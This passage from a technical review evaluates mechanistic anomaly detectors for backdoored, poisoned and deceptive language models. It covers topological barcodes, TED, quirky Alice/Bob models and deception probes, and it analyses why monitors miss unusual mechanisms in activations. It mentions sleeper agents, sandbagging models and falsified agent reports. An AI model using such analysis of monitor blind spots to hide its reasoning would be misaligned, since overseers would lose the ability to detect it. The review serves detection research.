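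Even that comparison favours the barcodes, because the barcode classifier uses 4,096 activations at once, while the linear classifiers use only one. Small differences are easier to detect in large groups. Suppose some measurement is higher on poisoned inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation. For single inputs, its AUROC is 0.53, barely above chance. The average over 4,096 independent inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the averages of clean and poisoned groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is above 0.9999. A fair baseline would also describe whole groups, for example by their means and covariances.

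Much smaller groups were enough in the middle and last layers of Mistral, where 30 subsamples of 100 activations from each condition gave perfect classification. But every group was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2026) criticises this because it means the method can't judge a single response. An attacker who sends one poisoned document among thousands of ordinary ones would hardly affect the barcode. If the poisoned input's cluster bar were twice as long as the average of the other 4,095, it would raise the average by about 0.02%.

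The subsamples also overlap. Drawing 64 groups of 4,096 takes 262,144 activations per condition, but the test set had only about 62,000 inputs, so the training and test groups must share most of their activations. The perfect scores are good evidence that these two collections of prompts differ, but weak evidence that a new collection of clean prompts would be classified as clean.

Training on poisoned groups also departs from anomaly detection, where the defender has only a trusted set. A detector could instead measure how far the 41 numbers summarizing a new group's barcodes are from those of trusted groups, but results from a classifier trained on both conditions don't show how well that would work.

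In another analysis, Fay and colleagues computed a separate barcode for each input. They plotted each position in the activation vector as a point whose coordinates are its values in two consecutive layers. Most points lie near the diagonal because activations change little from one layer to the next, but positions that change a lot can create loops. In Mistral, the total length of the loops was greater for clean inputs than for poisoned ones in early layers, and smaller from around layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the positions, so it depends on how particular positions change between layers. Llama 3 8B had a similar crossover at around layer 15, but in Phi-3-mini the total was greater for clean inputs throughout.

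These are averages over 1,000 inputs of each kind, so we can't infer from them how often a single input would be classified correctly. Fay and colleagues also suggest choosing layers without labels by finding those where the loop measure varies most across all inputs. That variance correlated with the difference between clean and poisoned inputs. Part of the correlation is automatic, because in a pool that is half clean and half poisoned, the total variance includes a quarter of the squared difference between the two averages. This contribution would almost vanish if poisoned inputs were rare.

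### Could the text itself produce the signature?

The prompts came from a dataset that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built in *Get my drift?* by inserting instructions into paragraphs from question-answering datasets. They acknowledge that this can make poisoned training examples longer than clean ones. To guard against a detector that simply measures length, they added multi-paragraph documents to the test data so that some clean inputs were long too.

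That helps with single inputs, because a detector that flagged all long texts would now raise many false alarms. It helps less when comparing large groups. If long documents are equally common in both groups but poisoned inputs still have extra text, poisoned inputs are longer on average, and even a small average difference is easy to see in 4,096 inputs.

Content may matter more than length. The clean documents were encyclopedia-style paragraphs, while the injected tasks in the test set included harmful questions, programming exercises and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Abdelnabi and colleagues prompted the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and recorded the activations at the end of that prompt. Poisoned inputs contain an extra request to list, from a different and varied source. More variety would spread the points apart and make them merge later,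 as in the signature, even if the model processed every request normally.

Scale is another possible explanation. If poisoned activations were 10% larger and otherwise the same, every merging distance and every loop's opening, closing and lifetime would also be 10% larger. Larger activations alone could produce two of the three parts of topological compression. Müller and Hein found that the length of activation vectors varies a lot between ordinary images, so a change in scale doesn't have to mean a new mechanism. The third part, the number of loops, doesn't depend on scale, but it had exceptions in two of the six models.

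A better control would insert text of the same length and variety that doesn't instruct the model to do anything. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a similar test on a linear classifier that separated clean from poisoned inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The classifier flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more often than the same questions when they occurred naturally in the text. Its signal also weakened when the prompt warned the model that the document contained instructions to ignore. This suggests that the classifier responds partly to how the model interprets the text, but there is no comparable evidence for the barcodes.

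Fay and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this question. For each input, they measured how evenly its 30 nearest neighbours spread out in different directions. In the middle layers, the neighbours were spread more evenly than for clean inputs when the model carried out an injected task, and less evenly when it refused. Injections that the model ignored resembled the ones it carried out. They should have resembled clean inputs if the measure reflected a switch to the attacker's task, so it may instead reflect the presence of the extra text. However, a model could also work on a request internally without acting on it.

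Fay and colleagues also tested the signature on attacks from a public competition, including some that participants designed to evade the linear classifier. In one layer of Mistral, the clean group had 12 loops and the attack group had 4. But the clean barcode had 64 cluster bars and the attack barcode had 50. Each distinct point starts one cluster bar, so the attack group apparently had fewer points, which by itself tends to produce fewer loops. The average merging distance was also lower for the attacks, contrary to the signature. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few points that merged very early, and prefer the median, which was slightly higher for the attacks.

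Their stated limitations are that they don't interpret what the loops mean and that they leave out higher-dimensional holes. They don't list text length, text content or the need for whole groups as limitations. They do say that linear methods can also separate the inputs and that they aim to describe the difference geometrically. The work is informative as a description, but it is weaker as evidence of an anomalous mechanism because the experiments didn't rule out simpler explanations.

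### Following an input's neighbours through the layers

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the word topology differently in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. Their method, TED, tracks which trusted examples are closest to an input as it passes through a classifier, rather than looking for loops.

TED assumes that a stop sign with a trigger still looks like a stop sign in the early layers but has to end up among speed-limit signs by the last one. It stores the activations of some trusted examples from every class. For a new input, it ranks all the trusted examples at each layer by their distance to the input, and records the rank of the closest one from the class that the network predicts.

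Suppose the trusted set contains ten stop signs and ten speed-limit signs. In an early layer, all ten stop signs might be closer to the triggered sign than any speed-limit sign, so the nearest speed-limit sign ranks 11th. It might rank 6th in a middle layer and 1st in the last. For an ordinary speed-limit sign, the ranks might be 1, 2 and 1. TED fits an outlier test, based on principal components, to the trusted examples' sequences of ranks, and flags inputs whose sequences are outliers.

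Unlike distances, ranks can be compared between layers, because rank 1 always means that the nearest trusted example belongs to the predicted class. Ranks also don't change if all the activations in a layer double in size. TED needs no poisoned examples and can check inputs as they arrive, unlike the barcode classifier.

Mo and colleagues tested it on a backdoor they designed to defeat detectors based on distances in a single layer. A second network produced a different trigger for each image, and the attacked network learned to respond to the trigger only on images from one class. The detectors got 1,000 clean images, with thresholds set to flag 5% of them.

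TED caught every image that activated the backdoor, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it also flagged 5.5% of clean images. Beatrix, an older detector that uses correlations between activations, caught 90% of the backdoor images. SCAn, which compares the average activations of subgroups, caught 36.5%.

The images with an inactive trigger are more interesting for mechanistic anomaly detection, because they are unusual inputs that the network still classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix flagged 47% of them, while TED flagged 4%, a slightly smaller share than it flagged of clean images. In this test, at least, TED responded to the backdoor being active and not just to a trigger being present.

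This is partly because TED uses the predicted class. An inactive trigger leaves the prediction correct, so the input's neighbours in the early layers belong to the predicted class. An ordinary mistake could therefore look like a backdoor. If the network classifies a muddy stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the image's neighbours in the early layers may be stop signs too.

TED did not beat the older detectors on every attack. On an earlier attack with a different trigger for each image, it caught 91.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while Beatrix caught 99%. TED's performance can also depend on which layers it uses. In a small four-layer network with another type of backdoor, its AUROC was 0.742 with only the convolutional layers and 0.985 with every layer. *TED++* (2025), which extends the method, describes backdoors that shift activations too little at each layer to be detected by checking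 any single layer, although the shifts add up to an abnormal path.

TED also needs a predicted class and trusted examples of that class. Mo and colleagues applied it to language models that classify text, but a model that writes free text has no obvious equivalent of a predicted class.

### Shortcuts between neurons

A third approach applies persistent homology to a network's neurons instead of its inputs. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) run many inputs through a network and calculate the correlation ρ between the activations of every pair of neurons. They define the distance between two neurons as 1 − ρ, so neurons active on the same inputs are close together, even if they are in different layers.

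A backdoor could create a loop in this space. Suppose four neurons lie in successive layers. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with the next, and neurons two layers apart have a correlation of 0.3. If the first and last have a correlation of only 0.1, the neurons form a chain and no loop appears. But suppose the first neuron detects a trigger and the last depends strongly on the first, so that their correlation is also 0.6. The four neurons then form a loop at a distance of 0.4, which stays open until neurons two layers apart are linked at 0.7.

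Zheng and colleagues looked for such loops in 70 image classifiers trained on clean handwritten digits and 70 trained on data with a backdoor. The backdoored networks had longer-lived loops, and the longest-lived one often included a link between an early and a late layer. They interpret this link as a shortcut, because a trigger is usually a small local pattern that early layers can recognise and that then determines the output. Neurons in the backdoored networks also merged at smaller distances. Fay and colleagues found merging at larger distances, but the results don't conflict because they measured distances between inputs, not neurons.

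In this comparison, the researchers ran triggered images through the networks, which a defender usually can't do. To build a practical detector, they altered clean images one pixel or small patch at a time, computed 12 topological features for each network, and trained a classifier on networks known to be clean or backdoored. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.81 for one that used the correlations directly. The loops therefore seem to add information, or at least to make it easier to learn from a small number of networks. On traffic-sign networks from a public competition, the AUROC was 0.87 for one architecture and 0.69 for another.

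Zheng and colleagues' detector comes closer to testing mechanism than the barcodes of inputs do, because it looks for a particular change in how parts of the network depend on each other. But it gives only one result for a whole network, so a defender could use it to decide whether to trust a downloaded model, but not to find out which inputs activate the backdoor.

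## How well do these detectors find unusual reasoning in language models?

A typical backdoor forces one output, such as the label "speed limit". Unusual reasoning in a language model is harder to spot, because the answer still depends on the question and may be correct. To test whether detectors can find it, researchers need models that reach their answers in two known ways, with a record of which way produced each answer. They have built such tests since 2023.

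### Fake diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced an early benchmark that turns the diamond in the vault into short Python programs. A robber and a protector act on a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements then check the list's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has overridden the checks for shine and printed contents, so all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

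The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate positives faked by tampering from real ones without any labelled fakes. Their trusted programs used only simple actions that can't produce a fake. One method, the "dirtiness" probe, comes close to anomaly detection. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that it will be most confident that the fakes are untrusted. This works only if fakes look stranger than real positives from unfamiliar programs.

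Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Three, including the dirtiness probe, also did so on stories about an AI that might deceive its auditor. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method beat the best simple baseline. The team used fixed datasets and did not train any model to evade the detectors.

### Alice, Bob and their names

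Four months later, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the models that most later experiments use. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob".

In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46. When asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, he says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. He judges whether a review is positive by looking for words from a list of 2,000 positive words. Alice and Bob often agree; for example, both reject 12 + 34 = 99.

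Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer, using easy questions with "Alice". They combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and scored it by Mahalanobis distance. On hard questions, the best versions of this detector distinguished "Bob" questions from "Alice" questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. They did so almost perfectly on most datasets where the model had learned to treat the two differently.

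But a detector could do well on this test just by responding to the absence of "Alice". In the arithmetic prompts, the name came right before the answer, next to the position where the probes read the activations.

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and kept the test names out of the trusted set, so that a new name no longer indicated Bob. With this change, detection on Mistral 7B got worse or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition (addition where the result wraps around at 113). In many cases it got much worse, so some of the original success must have come from the names.

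The older probe-based method also did significantly worse with the new names. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had expected a good probe to ignore the name.

Using more names doesn't completely remove the problem. The model has to identify the kind of name to choose a rule, so its activations probably contain this information even before it applies the rule. A detector may be responding to the kind of name rather than to the faulty reasoning.

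### The averages include quirks that the models never learned

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset. Among online detectors, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 and 0.762. Quantum entropy, an offline score, averaged 0.936 and 0.791.

Some models never learned to answer differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these cases because there would be no anomalous behaviour to detect. But their published averages match the results for individual datasets only if most of these cases are included. The Llama averages cover all ten datasets in the appendix. The Mistral averages for the local outlier factor and quantum entropy cover nine, including modular addition, where Mistral had not learned the quirk.

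It is also unclear which quirks Llama failed to learn. One passage lists science questions (SciQ), hemispheres and book authors, while another replaces book authors with natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. EleutherAI's second update confirms that NLI belongs on the list. It reports how strongly the name changed the answers, and at least one of the two characters did not behave as intended on each of SciQ, hemispheres and NLI.

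The table shows averages recalculated without the quirks that the models did not learn. The last column uses five datasets where both models learned the quirk: addition, subtraction, multiplication, population and sentiment. Both models also learned the quirk on squaring, but squaring is excluded because there are no published results for activation-based detectors on Mistral for that dataset.

| Model and score | Published average | Learned quirks only | Five shared datasets |
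|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.927 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Llama, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.843 | 0.798 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.791 | 0.904 | 0.865 |

Removing the unlearned quirks raises Llama's averages by 0.08 to 0.12, but Llama is still clearly worse on the five remaining datasets that the two models share. Their overall averages look similar after the removal, but they cover different datasets.

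The table leaves out the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral because there are two conflicting averages for it, 0.816 and 0.871. The second comes from EleutherAI's first update, and nobody has explained the difference. Whether the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor worked better on Mistral depends on which figure is right.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

Performance varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. In the table below, each AUROC combines scores from several layers, and an asterisk marks a quirk that the model had not learned.

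| Dataset | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, local outlier factor | Mistral, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999* | 1.000* |
| Squaring | 0.915 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Population | 0.581 | 0.538 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
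| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.658 | 0.975 |
| Hemisphere | 0.583* | 0.622* | 0.846 | 1.000 |
| NLI | 0.558* | 0.571* | 0.513 | 0.814 |
| SciQ | 0.572* | 0.386* | 0.619 | 0.637 |

The most worrying results are for Llama on population and sentiment. Llama had learned both quirks, but the local outlier factor performed close to chance on them, as did the Mahalanobis distance (0.491 and 0.541).

One of these failures occurred on the population data, where the normal test questions happened to be very different from the trusted set. Large cities count as easy, so the correct answer was yes for every trusted question and no for every hard question with an Alice-like name. This imbalance does not seem enough to explain the failure, because the detectors for Mistral were almost perfect despite it.

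The imbalance seems to have done more harm on SciQ, where the correct answer was nearly always yes on trusted questions and no on test questions. When Alice and Bob disagreed on a test question, Bob's answer was usually yes, like the correct answers in the trusted set. One of EleutherAI's probe-based detectors on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.55 where the two agreed and 0.12 where they disagreed, so in disagreements it usually ranked Alice's correct answers as more suspicious than Bob's wrong ones. It was probably responding to the answer rather than to how the model reached it.

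On average, the detectors did not depend on Bob giving a wrong answer. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. This is encouraging because a monitor that used only the answers could not detect anything when the two agree. But a detector that responded to the kind of name would also do well on both sets of questions.

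The quirks that the models failed to learn provide an accidental control. If a detector responds to faulty reasoning, it should perform at chance when the model treats both kinds of name alike. Llama's results on hemispheres and NLI roughly fit this. But the detectors separated the names almost perfectly on modular addition in Mistral, which had not learned that quirk. Mistral may have begun to compute something different for Bob that was too weak to change its answers, or the detectors may have recognised the kind of name. An AUROC near 1 in this test therefore does not prove that the model was using the faulty rule.

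### How far apart the activations have to be

EleutherAI found that one measurement largely predicted where the Mahalanobis distance would work. For each layer, the team compared the average test activations under the two kinds of name:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance of the test activations.

No detector had a high AUROC where S was below 0.01. Few had a low AUROC where S was above 0.1, and SciQ was the main exception. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

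Both thresholds are small. If the two groups are equally large, S = 0.1 means that the difference between them accounts for only 2.5% of the total variance. An idealised calculation shows why that can be enough for detection. Suppose the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all 4,096 directions. At S = 0.1, the squared distance between the two averages is about 410 times the variance in any one direction, which raises the squared Mahalanobis distance of Bob's prompts by about 410 on average. Normal prompts average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, so the AUROC is above 0.99. At S = 0.01, the increase is only about 41, and the AUROC is about 0.62.

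Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the calculation's agreement with the measured thresholds may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a detector can fail even when the activations contain the information it needs. At S = 0.01, the two groups' averages are still 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, so someone who knew that direction could separate the groups almost perfectly.

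A defender can't compute S in advance, because it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. As a substitute, EleutherAI tried measuring how much the model's output scores vary, but this explained only about 21% of the variation in separation.

Detection was also easier where the name had a larger effect on the answers, though this pattern was weaker across Mistral's datasets than across Llama's. Outside arithmetic, Llama was less confident than Mistral and gave more weight to the correct answer even when the name was Bob. Longer training would probably not have strengthened Llama's quirks, because the team had trained each model until its error on new questions began to rise.

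EleutherAI called these results discouraging because a model can apparently learn "practically important anomalous behaviour" that the detectors don't reliably find. For Llama, only the population and sentiment quirks support this conclusion, because the model had not properly learned the other three non-arithmetic quirks. Even so, the detectors clearly failed on two of the seven learned quirks, which is a high failure rate for a safety monitor.

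### Measuring what each component contributes

The scores described so far come from comparing the activations themselves. EleutherAI also tried to compare how much each component of the model affects the answer, which should reflect more directly how the model produces it.

The exact method is activation patching. It replaces a component's activation a with another value a + δ, recomputes the rest of the network, and measures the change in some output M, such as the model's preference for "yes" over "no":

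effect = M(a + δ) − M(a).

This requires a separate run for every component and every prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a faster approximation that uses the gradient ∇M(a), which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ.

One backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients in training, gives the estimates for all components at once. But the approximation treats the output as a straight line, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains. Suppose the output is M(a) = 4a − a², and we change a from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimated effect is 4 × 2 = 8, while the true effect is 4.

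Errors of this size occur in practice. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated effects were typically about twice the true effects and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27). In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two kinds of failure that can hide important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to the quadratic part of the curve, which one more gradient-based calculation can correct. EleutherAI's detectors predate this correction.

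For each attention head, Johnston and colleagues estimated how the answer would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. This gives each question one number per head, so the trusted questions form a new cloud of points. The researchers scored test questions against this cloud in the usual way. With the local outlier factor, the average AUROC was 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, about the same as with activations.

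Detectors based on estimated effects did not always succeed on the same datasets and layers as detectors based on activations. AUROCs correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 among activation-based detectors, but at only 0.60 between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on effects. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on effects. Where activation-based detectors performed at chance, effect-based detectors often did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.

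Combining activations and effects did not improve detection in EleutherAI's first update, although it should have. The Mahalanobis distance on activations alone averaged 0.871 on Mistral. Joining activations and effects into one vector gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843.

The results for individual datasets suggest that neither version really combined the two signals:

| Mahalanobis distance on Mistral | NLI | Population |
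|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| Effects | 0.908 | 0.927 |
| Joined into one vector | 0.468 | 1.000 |
| Average of both scores | 0.909 | 0.939 |

The joined vector behaved much like activations alone, probably because it contained thousands of activations and far fewer effects. The averaged score mostly followed the effects. Picking the better signal for each dataset would have given an average of 0.909 across datasets, but that requires labelled anomalies.

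EleutherAI may also have measured the wrong components. In a separate experiment, the team swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the kind of name. On several datasets, the connection between the MLPs in layers 30 and 31 appeared to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's answers. A detector that measures only attention heads would miss this connection. The experiment required known examples of both behaviours, so it can't serve as a detector. Keenan and colleagues later took a different approach, tracing behaviour to trusted examples without using activations.

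### Scoring many questions together

Scoring test questions as a group gave the largest improvement. Quantum entropy gives extra weight to directions in which the test group varies more than the trusted set does. On Mistral, its AUROC on sentiment was 0.975, compared with 0.658 for the local outlier factor. This fits the idealised calculation, in which the two kinds of name were easy to separate along the right direction but hard to separate by total distance.

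Access to the group did not guarantee better detection. On Mistral, two other offline scores, based on Gaussians fitted to the test data, averaged 0.828 and 0.778, both lower than the online local outlier factor.

The test also favoured offline methods, because anomalies were common and all came from the same faulty rule. EleutherAI points out that the advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. It is also uncertain what data the offline detectors had for Llama, because the second update describes easy examples of Bob's behaviour, while the published study describes unlabelled test questions.

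Grouping prompts also helps in more recent work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined eight models with backdoors, and in each one the group of prompts containing the trigger scored well above a random baseline. One backdoor was triggered by Harry Potter, and the test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts. The method depends on how the defender groups the prompts, because a trigger spread thinly across many groups would be harder to detect.

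### Other representations and adversarial images

EleutherAI also tested whether a better description of the activations would improve detection on Llama. Transforming them with a normalising flow barely changed the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, either on average or on any single dataset. This surprised the team, because the flow should change the shape of the distribution considerably. Two scores based on sparse features also did about as well as the plain distance. The detectors' failures on Llama therefore probably don't come from a poor choice of score alone.

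A small experiment with image classifiers also gave mixed results. On a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, it was no better than chance, while a detector based on estimated effects was slightly better than chance. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect, which is true only of the standard classifier. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

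### From faulty rules to deliberate deception

This research stems from the worry that a capable model might mislead people on purpose. A model that answers wrongly when it sees the name "Bob" is doing something much simpler, because it is probably just repeating a trained response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls this kind of behaviour conditioned deception. In strategic deception, by contrast, a model gives a false answer to make someone believe it.

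This difference could make deception easier or harder to detect than a quirk. A deceptive model may have to represent the truth, the false story and what its audience believes, and this extra computation could change its activations more than Bob's rule does. But the model might also do much of the same computation when it is honest, for example to represent what a user already knows. Experiments on quirky models can't show which effect is larger.

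One comparison suggests that good results on "sleeper agents" don't transfer easily to other settings. Sleeper agents are models that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained to behave well until a trigger appears. According to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), simple probes recognised the deceptive state in these models with an AUROC above 0.99, without any information about the trigger. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642. That average covers six datasets and excludes three arithmetic ones where the probe performed at or below chance.

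A probe for false statements may be poorly suited to Bob's answers, which are often right. Mallen and colleagues also found that the model's middle layers usually contained the correct answer even when Bob's answer was wrong. A quirky model can therefore represent the correct answer internally without any intention to hide it.

In tests closer to deception, detection succeeds on different tasks. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested four kinds of probe on eight models trained to pursue hidden goals. When the models were asked whether they had answered truthfully, the probes separated lies about the hidden goal from honest denials with median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. All four did worst, at 0.60 to 0.64, on a model that deliberately underperformed in mathematics, whereas arithmetic had been the easiest case for quirky models. These probes learned from labelled examples, so the results can be used to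 compare the tasks but not the detectors.

A detector with a high AUROC may also miss many anomalies if its false alarm rate has to be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were allowed on 1%. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs. If scores followed Gaussian distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.816 would catch about 15% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

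In more realistic tests, it is hard to establish that a model is deceiving anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed experiments on strategic deception and found that most relied on explicit prompts or strong guidance, and that none adequately separated strategic reasoning from learned patterns of conversation. With quirky models, researchers at least know the rule for each name, but they still have to check whether the model learned it, as the modular addition case shows.

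Failures on quirky models are therefore easier to interpret than successes. If a detector misses a simple rule that the model has clearly learned, we can't assume it will catch every subtler change in reasoning. A detector that succeeds could be responding to the name, the task or the answer, so its success is little evidence about deception until experiments rule these out. It is also unclear whether detection gets harder as models improve. Llama was the more capable model and the harder one to monitor, but Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

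## When does an unusual mechanism leave no mark on the activations?

A detector can miss an unusual mechanism because the mechanism's effect is small compared with normal variation, because it runs on the same components as ordinary behaviour, because its effect appears at a layer or token the detector doesn't cover, or because normal inputs already produce similar activations. For example, when Llama learned to judge cities and reviews by Bob's faulty rules, activation-based detectors scored close to chance on both tasks, even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

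Strictly speaking, two different prompts always leave a language model in different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a model starts from random weights, standard training has zero probability of giving two prompts exactly the same activations at the last token. They found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations across all tokens. A trigger in the prompt therefore always leaves some trace, but so does a harmless change such as a typo.

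### Dilution in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that, after whitening, follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. A normal input's squared distance from the mean is then a sum of 4,096 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5.

Now suppose an unusual mechanism shifts the activations by s standard deviations along one direction and changes nothing else. This adds s² to the average squared distance and 4s² to its variance. Sums of so many terms are close to normally distributed, so

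AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / √(4 × 4,096 + 4s²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A shift of 5 standard deviations adds only 25 to the average, which gives Φ(25/128.4) = Φ(0.19), or about 0.58. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector would catch about 2% of anomalies. To reach an AUROC of 0.95, the shift would have to be about 14.7 standard deviations.

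A detector given the direction could ignore the other 4,095 dimensions. Along that direction, normal inputs average 0 and anomalous ones average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√2), or 0.9998. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would catch more than 99% of anomalies.

The Gaussian assumption matters a lot, because the standard deviation of 90.5 requires the directions to vary independently. If some inputs have longer whitened vectors than others, all 4,096 terms of the squared distance rise and fall together. If lengths varied by 10%, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be about 820, and the shift of 5 would have an AUROC of only 0.51. Müller and Hein found that lengths in one image classifier varied far more than a Gaussian allows. The calculation also assumes that the detector uses the exact mean and covariance. A mechanism that both shifted activations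 and made them more variable would be easier to detect.

The amount of dilution can change as a network trains. Ren and colleagues followed a classifier of genetic sequences from 50,000 to 500,000 training steps. Its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the Mahalanobis distance got worse at spotting foreign sequences, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53. In contrast, fine-tuning a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC for recognising CIFAR-10 images as foreign from 0.67 to 0.94. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed variation that doesn't help to tell classes apart.

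### Scoring fewer directions

A detector can try to reduce dilution by scoring only some directions, say 100 of the 4,096. The AUROC rises from 0.58 to about 0.87 if those 100 contain the whole shift of 5, but falls to 0.5 if they contain none of it. They must contain about 16% of the squared shift to match the original 0.58, whereas 100 directions chosen at random would contain 2.4% on average. The choice therefore has to be much better than random, and Janiak and colleagues found that the useful directions differ from network to network.

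Another option is to score each input by its largest deviation along any one axis. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compared this score with the sum of squares for a shift along one of p axes. Detecting the shift with the sum of squares requires a size of at least about p^(1/4), while the largest deviation requires only about √(2 ln p). For 4,096 axes, these thresholds are 8 and 4.1. In the example with a shift of 5, scoring by the largest deviation gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

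This works only if the shift lines up with one of the axes. If the same shift is spread evenly over 100 axes, each moves by only 0.5. The largest of 4,096 normal deviations is typically about 3.8, so the shift barely changes the largest deviation, while the sum of squares detects it exactly as well as before.

The theory gives a rough guide to which score suits which shift. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest deviation is best for a shift along up to about 8 axes, and the sum of squares is close to the best possible for a shift spread over more than about 64. In between, it is better to check whether too many directions are moderately unusual, a method called higher criticism. If only the length of the shift is known, the sum of squares has the best worst-case performance of any test. Without knowing where to look, a detector can therefore avoid dilution only by favoring certain directions in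 advance. Sparse autoencoders do this by favoring the directions of their features, which helps if a mechanism shows up in a few of them.

Even a rough idea of the direction helps. Suppose a defender plants a known backdoor and measures its direction, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the direction of an unknown backdoor. The unknown backdoor shifts activations by 5 in its own direction, and so by 0.5 along the measured one. Scoring inputs along the measured direction gives an AUROC of 0.64, better than the full distance, if the shift has the expected sign.

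A direction computed from one backdoor carries over to some backdoors but not others. Mahmoud and colleagues took the average difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor, then used it to suppress others. This reduced success by 77% for a backdoor that forces refusals, 39% for one that gives unsafe advice, and 2% or less for two sentiment backdoors. The experiment tested control of the behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about detection.

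### Triggers that use ordinary attention heads

An unusual mechanism may also consist largely of components that the model regularly uses on normal inputs. Language models reuse many of their components across tasks. For example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes how induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, contribute to many tasks.

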